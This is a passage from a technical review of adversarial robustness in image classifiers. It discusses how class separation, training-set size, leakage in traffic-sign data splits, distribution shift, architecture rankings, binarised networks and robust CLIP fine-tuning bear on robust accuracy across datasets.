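Yang and colleagues measured ℓ∞ separation in four datasets. One of these, Restricted ImageNet, sorts ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, here at 64×64 pixels. The last column shows the separation between training images after the researchers shuffled the labels at random.

| Dataset | Budget ε | Separation needed (2ε) | Between training images | Between test and training images | Training images, random labels |
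|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.231 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.125 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.012 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.000 |

With the correct labels, the classes in all four datasets are far enough apart for the perturbation budgets used, once a few bad examples are removed. One SVHN image appeared twice, labelled first as a one and then as a five, and three ImageNet photographs appeared under both cat and dog. The MNIST classes would be far enough apart even at the dataset's usual budget of 0.3.

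However, CIFAR-10 also passes the separation test with random labels. A network could memorise those labels robustly, but it could not predict the labels of new images better than chance, because there is no pattern to learn. Passing the test is therefore very weak evidence that a network can learn to be robust. The ℓ∞ distance between two photographs is the largest difference between their corresponding pixel values, and two different photographs nearly always differ a lot somewhere. On average, the nearest CIFAR-10 training image with a different label is 0.479 away with the real labels and 0.476 away with random ones, so this distance depends almost entirely on things other than what the pictures show.

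The measurements also cover only the images in the datasets. In the CIFAR-10 training set, the closest images of different classes are about 54/255 apart, but Bartoldson and colleagues found attacked images within 8/255 of their originals that people assigned to a different class. Images that people would label differently can therefore be much closer together than any such pair in the training set.

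Separation also doesn't predict which dataset is easier to defend. SVHN's classes are less than half as far apart as CIFAR-10's, yet Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained networks had 54.2% robust accuracy on SVHN and 43.5% on CIFAR-10 under 10-step PGD. Under a stronger attack that targets each wrong class in turn, the scores were about 49% and 42%. The blurred and two-tone MNIST digits also differed in robustness, even though their ℓ2 separation was equal.

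Yang and colleagues did not measure class separation in GTSRB, a dataset of traffic signs. The smallest distance between images of different classes could be tiny there, because two very dark photographs of different signs may differ by only a few brightness levels at every pixel. One such pair would determine the separation of the whole dataset, even if all the other signs were far apart.

### Fitting the training images and failing on new ones

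To check whether real networks can be as robust as the theorem allows, Yang and colleagues trained some on the test images as well as the training images. Robust accuracy on the test images reached 99.99% for CIFAR-10 and 99.90% for SVHN. The network designs are therefore flexible enough to be robust, but networks trained only on the training set lack information about other images.

Normal training gives a similar picture. These are the robust accuracies of adversarially trained networks under 10-step PGD, at the budgets in the table above:

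| Dataset | Training images | Robust accuracy, training images | Robust accuracy, test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 99.9% | 98.0% |
| SVHN | 73,257 | 79.9% | 54.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 93.5% | 43.5% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 257,748 | 90.5% | 82.3% |

The CIFAR-10 network is more robust than the SVHN network on training images but less robust on test images. CIFAR-10's score is low because the network's robustness doesn't carry over to new photographs, as Ding and colleagues also found. The small loss on Restricted ImageNet may be partly due to its larger training set, but its perturbation budget is also only about a sixth of CIFAR-10's.

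Yang and colleagues tried to narrow the gap in robust accuracy between training and test images with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. With TRADES on CIFAR-10, the gap shrank from 43 points to 26, mostly because robust accuracy on the training images fell. Robust accuracy on the test images rose only from 48.6% to 52.3%.

### How many examples robust learning needs

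Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that learning a robust classifier can take far more examples than learning an accurate one. Their Gaussian model has two equally common classes. Each image is a list of *d* numbers, made by adding random noise to the centre of its class, which is either θ or −θ. The entries of θ have a typical size of 1, and the noise in each entry has standard deviation σ, which may be as large as a small constant times *d*^(1/4).

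One training example is enough to classify new images with at most 1% error. The classifier uses that example as a template, reversing its signs if it belongs to the class centred on −θ. It scores a new image by multiplying it by the template entry by entry and adding up the results. The signal contributes about *d* to the total, because the contributions from all *d* entries have the same sign. The noise terms mostly cancel and contribute about σ²√*d*, which is a small fraction of *d*.

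An ℓ∞ attacker can shift this score by ε times the sum of the absolute values in the template. A template made from one example is mostly noise, so the shift is about εσ*d*, which exceeds the signal when ε is above about 1/σ. Averaging *n* examples to make the template reduces both the noise and the attacker's shift by a factor of √*n*. The classifier is then robust when *n* is above about ε²σ², which at the highest noise level is proportional to ε²√*d*.

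No other method of learning can do much better. Schmidt and colleagues proved that the number of examples needed satisfies

$$\frac{c}{\log d} \le \frac{n}{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}} \le c'$$

where *c* and *c′* are constants. With fewer examples than the lower limit, the robust error of any classifier is close to 50%, which is what it would get by always giving the same answer. In the proof, the attacker uses the training examples to estimate each class centre and subtracts the estimate from every image of that class. What remains gives no clue to the class that anyone could have learned from those examples. When there are few examples, the best estimate of the centre is close to zero, so subtracting it stays within the budget.

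For a fixed ε, the number of training examples needed for robustness grows with √*d*, which is about 55 for a 32×32 colour image and 388 for a 224×224 one. These values can't be used to predict how many real photographs are needed, because the constants are unknown and neighbouring pixels are far from independent.

The two classes in the Gaussian model overlap slightly, but robust linear classification can require extra data even without overlap. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) shows this for data on which a perfectly robust linear classifier exists and the number of examples needed for ordinary accuracy doesn't depend on *d*. The robust error after *n* examples can still fall no faster than in proportion to *d*/*n*. CIFAR-10 also seems to combine separated classes with a need for a lot of data.

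### Data that need no extra examples

Schmidt and colleagues also analysed a Bernoulli model, in which every value is either −1 or +1. The two classes have exactly opposite typical patterns, and each value in an image matches the pattern of its class with probability 1/2 + τ, where τ is small, about *d*^(−1/4). As before, a single example is enough for ordinary accuracy, but a linear classifier needs on the order of √*d* examples, up to a logarithmic factor, to withstand attacks of about size τ.

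A classifier that first rounds every value to −1 or +1 doesn't need these extra examples. As with the two-tone photographs, rounding undoes the attack (here, any change smaller than 1), so one example is enough for robust accuracy too. Two datasets that are equally easy to classify can therefore need very different numbers of examples to train a robust classifier.

MNIST images are nearly binary, and the results on them matched the Bernoulli model's prediction. When Schmidt and colleagues built a thresholding layer into their networks, the networks needed far fewer training images to reach the same robust accuracy. At a budget of 0.1, adding this layer made the networks almost as robust as the best published ones, with no other change to the design or training. On CIFAR-10, the layer made no significant difference.

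In experiments on random, class-balanced subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, networks needed many more training images to reach a given robust accuracy under 20-step PGD than to reach the same clean accuracy. SVHN is the most informative case because it has over 600,000 training images when its extra set is included. Clean accuracy levelled off long before robust accuracy did, so a training set just large enough to maximize clean accuracy may be far too small for robustness.

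### Evidence from much larger training sets

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, the 2025 study that also tested people on masked photographs, compared 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. All were tested on ImageNet. For a training set of *N* images, the average attack success rate followed

$$\text{attack success rate (\%)} = 55.53 - 3.16\,\log_{10} N$$

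Each tenfold increase in data lowered the attack success rate by about 3.2 percentage points. Over the full 18,000-fold increase, the formula gives a fall from about 36% to 23%.

These attacks are quite different from PGD and AutoAttack. They were black-box, had no limit on the size of the change, and included geometric masks, pasted objects, image corruptions and artistic versions of the objects, so the formula can't be used to predict robust accuracy at 8/255. The formula also mixes the effect of data with that of model size, because models trained on more data tended to be larger (a correlation of 0.59). Models ten times larger had an attack success rate 13.4 points lower, but that figure also mixes the two effects.

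The choice of images mattered as well. DINOv2-G, trained without labels on a carefully selected collection, had the lowest attack success rate at 10.3%. Two SigLIP models came close but were trained on about 155 times as much data.

For small ℓ∞ changes, the better evidence is the CIFAR-10 scaling work of Bartoldson and colleagues, who measured robustness with AutoAttack. Their best model, trained with 300 million synthetic images, scores almost 30 points higher than the original Mądry network. It is also much larger and has a better training recipe, so the extra data explain only part of the improvement. Still, the result fits the theory that CIFAR-10's own 50,000 photographs are too few for robust training.

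A shortage of data may also explain why STL-10 came last in Sow and colleagues' experiments. Like CIFAR-10, it has ten classes of photographs, but it has only 5,000 labelled training images.

### Traffic signs that differ in one attribute

Each class of traffic sign has one fixed design, so two "no entry" signs differ mainly in lighting, distance, angle, blur and whatever is partly hiding them. Cats, by contrast, vary in colour, pose and background. Less variation within a class should mean that fewer training examples are needed to cover it. However, some signs are nearly identical to signs of another class.

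Chen and Zhao (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, described each GTSRB class by four attributes: colour, shape, symbol and text. The distance between two classes is the number of attributes in which they differ. Every class has a unique combination of attribute values, but the smallest distance is 1. The signs for speed limits of 30 and 50, for example, have the same colours and shape and differ only in the number shown.

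Chen and Zhao wanted a larger distance because of how their classifier works. A network recognises each attribute separately, and a probabilistic model then infers the sign. If the smallest distance between classes is *D*, their robust version can tolerate up to

$$\left\lfloor \frac{D-1}{2} \right\rfloor$$

wrong attributes, much as an error-correcting code repairs a few wrong digits. At a distance of 1 it can tolerate none. They therefore kept 29 of the 43 classes and merged them into four groups: eight speed limits, twelve warning signs, eight signs that prescribe a direction, and the priority-road sign. The smallest distance between groups is 3, so one attribute can be wrong.

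The wider distance did not produce the expected benefit. Chen and Zhao attacked one attribute at a time using PGD with ℓ∞ budgets from about 8/255 to 28/255. On images made of five digits, where the smallest distance was 5, the robust version kept over 80% accuracy at the largest budget, while the ordinary version fell below 40%. On signs, the two versions performed about equally. An attack on one attribute also corrupted the others, apparently because the network had learned shortcuts. Every diamond-shaped sign in this subset is white, for example, so the network could use shape to guess colour. Adversarial training of the attribute network weakened these links between attributes and made both versions more robust.

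Distance in attributes therefore helps only if an attacker can't change several attributes at once. The regrouped task is also much easier than the original. A classifier that mistakes a speed limit of 30 for 120 still gets the right group, so the score doesn't count the confusions between similar signs that make GTSRB hard.

### Thirty frames of every sign

GTSRB contains far fewer signs than images. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues made it from about ten hours of video recorded while driving in Germany (*Man vs. Computer*, 2012). They took 30 evenly spaced frames of each physical sign as the car approached it, and left out signs with fewer than 30 frames. According to the Institut für Neuroinformatik, which hosts the dataset, each physical sign supplies only one such set of frames.

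GTSRB has about 30 frames of each physical sign, so its 39,209 training images show only about 1,300 signs, and its 12,630 test images show 421. A class with about 200 training images contains roughly seven signs. The frames of one sign differ, since distant frames have low resolution and close ones can be blurred, but they are far from equivalent to 30 independent examples. The traffic-sign advantage is more surprising given that CIFAR-10 has 50,000 separate photographs for ten classes, while GTSRB has about 1,300 separate signs for 43. The amount of data can't explain why signs are easier to defend, unless signs need far fewer examples.

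The official split assigns whole signs at random, so all 30 frames of a sign are in either the training set or the test set. Stallkamp and colleagues point out that the two sets would not be independent otherwise. The official test therefore measures performance on signs the network has never seen. *The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2011) describes a 2011 contest on the same data in which one method compared images by the directions of their edges and copied the label of the most similar training image. It was right only about 73% to 74% of the time, while a linear classifier using the same features was right about 95% to 96%. Even with fixed designs, then, the most similar training image by this measure often shows a different kind of sign.

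Randomly re-splitting the individual images breaks this independence. If 80% of the images go into the training set, it will contain on average 23 of the other 29 frames of a test image's sign. Both clean and robust accuracy should rise, because the network is tested on near-copies of its training images. Nobody seems to have measured the effect on robust accuracy. For CIFAR-10, the 50-point gap between training and test images gives some idea of how much an exact copy would raise it, and a neighbouring video frame would presumably raise it less.

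The size of a published split is a partial check on whether it keeps sequences whole. A set of complete 30-frame sequences should contain a multiple of 30 images, or one fewer, since a single frame is missing from the training data. The common validation set has 4,410 images, which is 147 times 30. Chen and Zhao's test set has 2,761 images, one more than a multiple of 30, so it can't consist only of complete sequences. The sizes of their three sets match an 80%, 10% and 10% split of individual images. Their clean accuracy of over 99% may therefore be partly due to the same signs appearing in both the training and test sets, although four broad groups are easy to tell apart anyway.

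### Distance from the training images

If robustness depends on how well the training data cover a class, attacks should succeed more often on test images that are unlike anything in the training set. Zhang and colleagues tested this in 2019 on CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. They passed each image through a network and used the activations of one of its last layers as the image's features. They then measured a test image's distance from the training set as the average ℓ2 distance between its features and those of the five nearest training images.

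They then grouped the test images by distance and ran the Carlini–Wagner attack at 8/255 on those the network classified correctly. For CIFAR-10 they attacked the Mądry network, and for signs they trained a network with the same design and settings. As with traffic signs, the attack succeeded much more often on CIFAR-10 images that were far from the training set. The trend was the same when they used features from an ordinary network, or averaged over 10, 100 or 1,000 neighbours instead of five.

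This supports the idea that robustness is mostly limited to images near the training data, and it is another reason to expect higher scores from a random re-split of GTSRB. It doesn't prove that distance is the cause, because a dark or blurred sign may be far from the training images and also have little contrast for the attacker to remove. Adding clear photographs of unusual signs to the training set, then attacking similar test signs again, would help to separate the effect of distance from that of low contrast.

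Comparing whole datasets gives a less consistent result. The average distance from the training set, scaled to allow comparison, was 0.40 for MNIST, 0.42 for Fashion-MNIST and 0.67 for CIFAR-10, with attack success rates of 9.7%, 6.4% and 37.9%. CIFAR-10 was the most distant and the easiest to attack, but Fashion-MNIST was slightly more distant than MNIST and harder to attack. The attack budgets also differed, at 0.3, 0.1 and 8/255 respectively. Zhang and colleagues did not include traffic signs in this comparison, so it can't show whether sign images are typically closer to their training set than CIFAR-10 images are.

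### The number of classes

With more classes, an attacker has more wrong labels to aim for. Replacing a network's labels with broader groups can't make it easier to attack, because every attack that changes the group also changes the original label, while some attacks that change the label leave the group the same. Merging classes also can't reduce class separation, since it only removes pairs of images from the comparison.

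The number of classes alone is a poor guide to robustness. If an attacker had an independent 5% chance of reaching each wrong class, a correctly classified image would stay correctly classified 63% of the time with 10 classes, 12% with 43 and less than 1% with 100. Real scores don't follow this pattern. Traffic signs, with 43 classes, are easier to defend than CIFAR-10, with 10, and even on CIFAR-100 more than half of the leading model's correct answers stay correct under attack. Probably only the few classes that resemble the true one matter.

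The gap in robust accuracy between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 could come from the number of classes, how similar they are or the number of images in each. Researchers could train networks on CIFAR-10 with only 500 images per class, as in CIFAR-100. If robust accuracy fell most of the way to the CIFAR-100 level, the shortage of images would be the main cause. They could also score CIFAR-100 networks on the 20 official groups of related classes in CIFAR-100. A large rise in robust accuracy would point to confusion between similar classes.

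AutoAttack can also be weaker on datasets with many classes. Its targeted part tries nine wrong classes, which is all of them on CIFAR-10 but only nine of 42 on GTSRB and nine of 99 on CIFAR-100. The remaining classes are usually unlikely targets, so the effect is probably small, but it would slightly raise the GTSRB score.

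## Which results carry over from one dataset to another

People who say that a robustness result "carries over" to another dataset may mean any of four things:

- A trained model keeps its robust accuracy on new data.
- The ranking of models stays the same, even if all their scores fall.
- A training method or network design that helps on one dataset also helps when researchers train new models on another.
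- An explanation holds generally. If a shortage of images makes one dataset hard to defend, for example, it should do the same elsewhere.

Evidence that one kind of result carries over to another dataset may not show that other kinds do. For example, a model may lose a third of its robust accuracy on new photographs and still rank first. A training method may also help on every dataset even if no single model works on more than one.

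### 706 models on shifted images

*OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is the largest test of whether scores and rankings carry over. It covers 706 models. The researchers took 187 from RobustBench and other published work and trained the other 519 themselves. Most are CIFAR-10 models trained against ℓ∞ or ℓ2 attacks, or ImageNet models trained against ℓ∞ attacks.

The benchmark has 23 data shifts. Eight are natural shifts, which are new collections of pictures of the same classes, four for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet. The other 15 are artificial corruptions such as noise, blur, fog and low contrast, each at five levels of severity. Each model is tested against the same kind of attack that was used in its training. The natural shifts and the corruptions each count for half of a model's overall score.

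Six further tests keep the original images but use a different attack. One uses a larger budget and another a different norm. The other four don't use an ℓp norm to limit changes to the image. ReColor alters colours, StAdv moves pixels around, and PPGD and LPA limit changes using a learned measure of how different two images look.

| Models | Average loss, shifted images | Average loss, new attacks | Predicted ceiling, shifted images | Predicted ceiling, new attacks |
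|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 18 points | 18 points | 66% | 52% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 20 points | 42 points | 71% | 35% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 27 points | 22 points | 43% | 52% |

The losses in robust accuracy are large, and they vary a lot between shifts. CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models lost 38 percentage points on average on CIFAR10-R, a natural shift, 32 on low-contrast images and 30 on foggy ones, but only 8 to 12 on the three kinds of noise.

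Part of the loss in robust accuracy comes from lower clean accuracy. The CIFAR-10 model with the highest original robust accuracy, a WideResNet-70-16, fell from 93.3% to 76.0% clean accuracy and from 70.8% to 44.5% robust accuracy on the shifted images. Its implied attack success rate rose from about 24% to 41%. Splitting the 26-point loss as before gives about 12 points from lower clean accuracy and 15 from the higher attack success rate, so an ordinary accuracy test on the new images would not have shown over half of the loss.

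### A nearly straight line

Although scores fall, they fall in a predictable way. For the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models, with *R* for robust accuracy on the original test images in per cent, Li and colleagues fitted these two lines:

$$R_{\text{natural}} \approx 0.64\,R - 6.3 \qquad\qquad R_{\text{corrupted}} \approx 0.79\,R - 4.2$$

The lines fit very closely, with an *R*² (the share of the variation between models that a line accounts for) of 0.99 for natural shifts and 0.98 for corruptions. Models that scored ten points higher on the original test set scored about six points higher on new photographs and about eight points higher on corrupted ones.

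Li and colleagues point out that the most robust models lose the most points. On average across shifted images and new attacks, the top model lost about 31 points, while a much weaker one, which started at 43.3%, lost about 18. Both lost a little over 40% of their starting score, so strong models are not proportionally more fragile.

Robust accuracy on the original images is the right quantity for predicting robust accuracy on shifted images. For CIFAR-10 models, clean accuracy on the original images had no evident relation to robust accuracy on the shifted ones. Models also differ in how they trade clean accuracy against robust accuracy, so someone who knows only a model's clean accuracy can't make this prediction.

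Predicting robust accuracy in a new setting may not require labelled images from that setting. Li and colleagues measured how often pairs of robust models classified attacked images the same way. Agreement on the original images predicted agreement on the shifted ones with an *R*² of 0.99 for CIFAR-10.1 and 0.95 for impulse noise, almost as well as robust accuracy on the original images predicted robust accuracy on the shifted ones. They conclude that an existing method for estimating clean accuracy without labels should also work for robust accuracy.

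The ceilings in the table come from extending each line to a model with 100% robust accuracy on the original images. For CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models, that gives 57.7% on natural shifts and 74.8% on corruptions, an average of 66%. This is far beyond the data, since the best model in the study scored about 71% on the original images. A perfect score may also be impossible. If the limit on CIFAR-10 is nearer the 90% that Bartoldson and colleagues estimated, the same lines give an average of about 59%. The published version, *OODRobustBench* (2024), concludes that existing methods are unlikely to reach high robustness under shift. That seems right if future models trained with those methods follow the same lines, but a new training method could produce models that follow a different line.

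Some shifts have a much flatter slope. For ImageNet models in fog, the slope is about 0.1, so a gain of ten points on the original images brings only about one point in fog.

### Models that break the trend

The ranking of models holds under most shifts in the data, but it is least reliable at the top of the leaderboard, where people would most like to use it. The correlation between robust accuracy on the original and shifted data is weaker for noise, fog, contrast and two of the natural shifts, CIFAR10-R and ImageNet-A. When Li and colleagues left out the weaker models, the correlation for these shifts dropped further. A line through models from 20% to 70% robust accuracy can fit very well and still be a poor guide to which of two models at 66% and 67% will do better on new images.

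A model by Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli lost 46 points under Gaussian noise, while the average model lost 9. It fell from 22nd place to 57th overall. Some models trained with heavy data augmentation, which alters training images to add variety, had a similar but milder problem. Li and colleagues do not explain these failures.

Changing the attack caused larger upsets. A model by Pang, Yang and colleagues rose from 70th place to 3rd because it did far better than expected against the new attacks, and one by Bai and colleagues rose from 2nd to 1st for the same reason:

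| CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ model | Original test | Shifted images | New attacks | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 | 70.8% | 44.5% | 35.8% | 1 | 2 |
| Bai and colleagues | 69.5% | 43.3% | 46.7% | 2 | 1 |
| Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli | 61.0% | 35.1% | 30.2% | 22 | 57 |
| Pang, Yang and colleagues | 53.8% | 32.5% | 46.2% | 70 | 3 |

Li and colleagues measure such departures by subtracting the score the line predicts from the score the model achieves. Against the new attacks, the Pang model is 16.2 points above its line and the Bai model 9.4. Advantages this large might be real, or the new attacks might happen to work badly on these two models, as plain PGD did on several earlier defences.

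A ranking of models is more likely to hold under a new attack if that attack is similar to the old one. When the new attack had a larger budget or a different ℓp norm, *R*² stayed above 0.7 in every group of models, so a better score at 8/255 is decent evidence of a better score at 12/255. Robustness to ℓ∞ attacks also predicted robustness to ReColor fairly well. For CIFAR-10 models, however, ℓ∞ robustness had almost no relation to robustness against LPA or against StAdv, which bends the image.

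### The classes stay the same

All 23 of Li and colleagues' data shifts change the pictures but keep the same classes, leaving out any the model has never seen. The lines therefore describe how a CIFAR-10 model performs on other pictures of the same ten kinds of animals and vehicles. They can't be used to predict results on traffic signs from results on CIFAR-10, because researchers have to train a new model for traffic signs.

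Using these lines to predict robustness on a different dataset gives a badly wrong answer. Sow and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had 45.2% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, for which the average of the two lines predicts about 27% on shifted images. Their traffic-sign network scored 57.8%. The lines don't apply to that network because it was both trained and tested on signs, so it hasn't undergone a shift.

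Even the general relation may need to be fitted again for road signs. The predicted ceiling under data shift is 66% for CIFAR-10 but 43% for ImageNet, so the slope and intercept already differ between two sets of photographs. To fit a line for road signs, researchers would need many robust sign models and a second set of images of the same signs, taken with other cameras or in other weather.

Some evidence suggests that robustness to natural changes can carry over between traffic-sign datasets. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) trained a network on one such dataset, GTSRB, to imitate changes in brightness, then used it to create extra training images for another, CURE-TSR. Ordinary classifiers had around 40% accuracy on CURE-TSR's dark images, while classifiers trained with the extra images had between 60% and 70%. The experiment transferred a way of making training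 data and did not test adversarial attacks.

### 6,466 architectures on three datasets

Testing whether a network design that is robust on one dataset is also robust on another requires training every design on both. Two groups did this for the same 6,466 small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet16-120, which contains images from 120 ImageNet classes, shrunk to 16×16 pixels. The designs cover every distinct way to assign one of five operations, such as a 3×3 convolution, pooling or no connection, to each of six connections in a repeated block.

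Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023), in *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, attacked networks that had only ordinary training. They compared rankings with Kendall's coefficient, which looks at every pair of networks:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

A correlation of 1 means that two rankings are identical, and 0 means that a pair of designs is as likely to switch places as to keep its order. Rankings under FGSM were positively correlated across the three datasets. Under the stronger, multi-step attacks, the correlation was close to zero or negative. On this evidence, knowing which design is most robust on CIFAR-10 would not help in choosing one for CIFAR-100.

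In *Robust NAS Under Adversarial Training*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) got the opposite result after adversarial training. They trained each design three times on each dataset with 7-step PGD at 8/255, about 58,000 training runs in all. They report that the designs' rankings by average robust accuracy are highly correlated between datasets, but don't give a coefficient.

The difference probably arises because ordinary networks have almost no robustness at normal budgets, and when most networks score near zero, tiny accidental differences decide their order. One of Jung and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, for example, scored 29.5% under PGD at 1/255, 3.4% at 2/255 and zero at 4/255. Near-zero scores can't be the full explanation, though, because the designs still differed widely at 1/255, where the best scored 54% under the version of PGD that sets its own step size.

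Wu, Liu and colleagues compared the two sets of CIFAR-10 networks directly, using Spearman's coefficient, another measure of agreement between rankings that runs from −1 to 1. These are the correlations with robust accuracy after adversarial training, under PGD at 8/255:

| Ranking of the same designs by | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| PGD accuracy after ordinary training | 0.382 |
| FGSM accuracy after ordinary training | 0.937 |
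| Clean accuracy after ordinary training | 0.970 |
| Clean accuracy after adversarial training | 0.985 |

So an undefended network's clean accuracy predicts how robust its design will become much better than its own score under PGD does. The near-perfect agreement in the last row also suggests that the rankings carry over between datasets because designs that learn well do so on all three, and these designs become more robust than others after adversarial training.

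The best design on one dataset may not be the best on another, even though scores correlate highly across thousands of designs. Many of the 6,466 designs are poor because they lack useful connections, and these are easy to separate from decent ones. The top designs differ very little. On CIFAR-10, the best had 48.2% robust accuracy, while random search, which tries 150 designs and keeps the best, averaged about 47%. All three datasets consist of small photographs of objects and animals, so we can't tell from either study whether the ranking would hold on road signs.

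Designs with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 generally did better on CIFAR-10 images corrupted at the highest severity, with correlations above 0.9 for 14 of the 15 corruptions. The exception was low contrast, where the correlation was about −0.56, so designs that resisted attacks better tended to do worse even though the classes were the same.

The ranking of training methods can also differ between datasets. In Rao and colleagues' patch experiments, training with randomly placed patches beat training with the full location search on CIFAR-10, but had almost twice its robust error on traffic signs. The two methods used different numbers of attack steps, which may explain some of this reversal.

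### Binarised networks change places

A binarised network restricts its weights and internal signals to −1 and +1 so that it can run on cheap hardware. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ARBiBench*, compared seven ways of binarising a ResNet-18 with the full-precision original. None of the networks had adversarial training. The scores are robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy, the share of correct answers that survive the attack:

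| Networks | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, average of five attacks | ImageNet, PGD | ImageNet, average of five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 7.9% | 32.2% | 2.5% | 14.2% |
| Seven binarised versions | 0% to 4.6% | 6.1% to 20.8% | 5.7% to 26.3% | 27.1% to 50.5% |

Every binarised network was less robust than its original on CIFAR-10 and more robust on ImageNet. The ℓ∞ budget was 0.03 (about 8/255) on CIFAR-10 and a tenth of that on ImageNet, where the larger budget reduced the binarised networks' accuracy to zero. The difference in budget doesn't seem to cause the reversal, because within each dataset the ranking was the same at nearly all the budgets tested.

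Weak attacks are another possible cause. Binarisation uses a step function with no useful gradient, so the attacker has to substitute an approximate one, and earlier researchers found that this can make such networks look more robust than they are. But the same approximation didn't make the binarised networks look more robust on CIFAR-10, and on ImageNet they also did better than the original against the three attacks that use the network's output scores instead of its gradients.

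Zhao, Zhang and colleagues then looked for the property of the data that matters. They built a ten-class version of ImageNet with as many images as CIFAR-10 and changed one thing at a time, using one binarisation method and PGD:

- **Images per class.** With 6,000 images per class, the full-precision network was more robust. As the number fell to 1,200, close to ImageNet's own figure, the binarised network overtook it.
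- **Resolution.** The full-precision network was more robust at 32×32, 128×128 and 224×224, so image size doesn't explain the reversal.
- **Network size.** They couldn't add hundreds of classes with 6,000 images each, so they made the networks narrower instead, on the reasoning that too many classes and too small a network both leave it overstretched. At a quarter of the width the two networks were almost level, and at an eighth the binarised one was ahead.

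The test of network size is indirect, since a narrow network with ten classes may not behave like a wide one with a thousand. The test of images per class is more convincing because it reproduced the reversal within one set of photographs. A later version of *ARBiBench* also attributes the reversal to the amount of data and the capacity of the network. Binarised networks are therefore more robust in some settings and less robust in others, and testing on CIFAR-10 alone would have led to the wrong conclusion about ImageNet.

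### Robust pretrained models

Many developers now adapt a network that someone else has trained on a huge dataset instead of training one from scratch, so it matters whether robustness survives the adaptation. The simplest method, a linear probe, keeps the pretrained network frozen and trains only a final layer on the new classes. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) compared the accuracy that pretrained ResNets lost under attack on ImageNet with the accuracy they lost under attack on other datasets after linear probing. The two rankings agreed closely, with Spearman correlations between 0.79 and 0.93 depending on the attack, which is unsurprising because nearly all of the network is the same in both tests.

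Robustness on the original dataset is less closely linked to robustness on a new one when the whole network is retrained. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) adapted 40 pretrained networks to six datasets with little training data, using two forms of adversarial training and three adaptation procedures. It tested all 1,440 combinations on clean images, on corrupted images and under three kinds of ℓp attack. When computing time was short, adversarially pretrained networks did best. With 50 passes through the new data and all weights trainable, convolutional networks with ordinary supervised pretraining on large collections often did best. Robust pretraining also brought limited extra benefit in larger networks. A developer with enough computing power may therefore do better to start from a non-robust network. These findings are mostly averages over the six datasets, so they are only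 weak evidence about any other dataset.

Vision-language models can be tested on new classes without retraining. CLIP, the best known, learned to match pictures with captions. It classifies an image by comparing it with a written description of each class, so the user can change the classes by replacing "a photo of a cat" with "a stop sign". Ordinary CLIP has almost no adversarial robustness, but several groups have fine-tuned it on adversarial examples from one dataset and tested it on others.

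*CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) compares three such methods, TeCoA, PMG-AFT and FARE. The fine-tuning images came from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy:

| Test data | Original CLIP | TeCoA | PMG-AFT | FARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet | 57.6%, 0.4% | 70.9%, 48.0% | 66.9%, 43.8% | 73.6%, 27.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.1%, 0.9% | 64.6%, 33.3% | 70.7%, 39.5% | 74.4%, 20.6% |
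| CIFAR-100 | 57.1%, 0.3% | 36.0%, 18.3% | 40.3%, 20.8% | 46.7%, 11.7% |
| STL-10 | 96.4%, 12.2% | 87.4%, 69.7% | 88.6%, 72.4% | 91.7%, 59.6% |

Some robustness carries over to datasets not used in fine-tuning, but the same TeCoA model scores anywhere from 18.3% to 69.7% depending on the dataset. The ranking of the models carries over only in part. FARE is third on all four datasets, but TeCoA beats PMG-AFT by four points on TinyImageNet and loses to it on the other three. PMG-AFT probably does better on new data because its fine-tuning keeps the network closer to the original CLIP.

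The change in clean accuracy also depends on the dataset. Compared with the original CLIP, TeCoA gained 13 points on TinyImageNet but lost 21 on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025), with tests on 13 datasets, likewise found that robust versions of CLIP kept far more accuracy under attack but lost some clean accuracy.

The order of the datasets changed as well. STL-10 came last, well behind CIFAR-10, when Sow and colleagues trained networks from scratch, but it is by far the easiest of the four to defend for all three fine-tuned CLIP models. STL-10 has a small labelled training set, which would hurt a network trained on it from scratch but makes no difference to CLIP. Its photographs are also larger than CIFAR-10's, which may suit a model that takes 224×224 images. Either way, how hard a dataset is to defend depends partly on what the model has learned from other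 data.

More recent papers test on more datasets but usually report averages. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and reports better average results than earlier methods across ImageNet and 14 other datasets. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) fine-tuned only on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and beat FARE by an average of 1.2 points at a budget of 2/255 and 1.4 points at 4/255. With 1,000 test images per dataset, leads that small could easily reverse on individual datasets.

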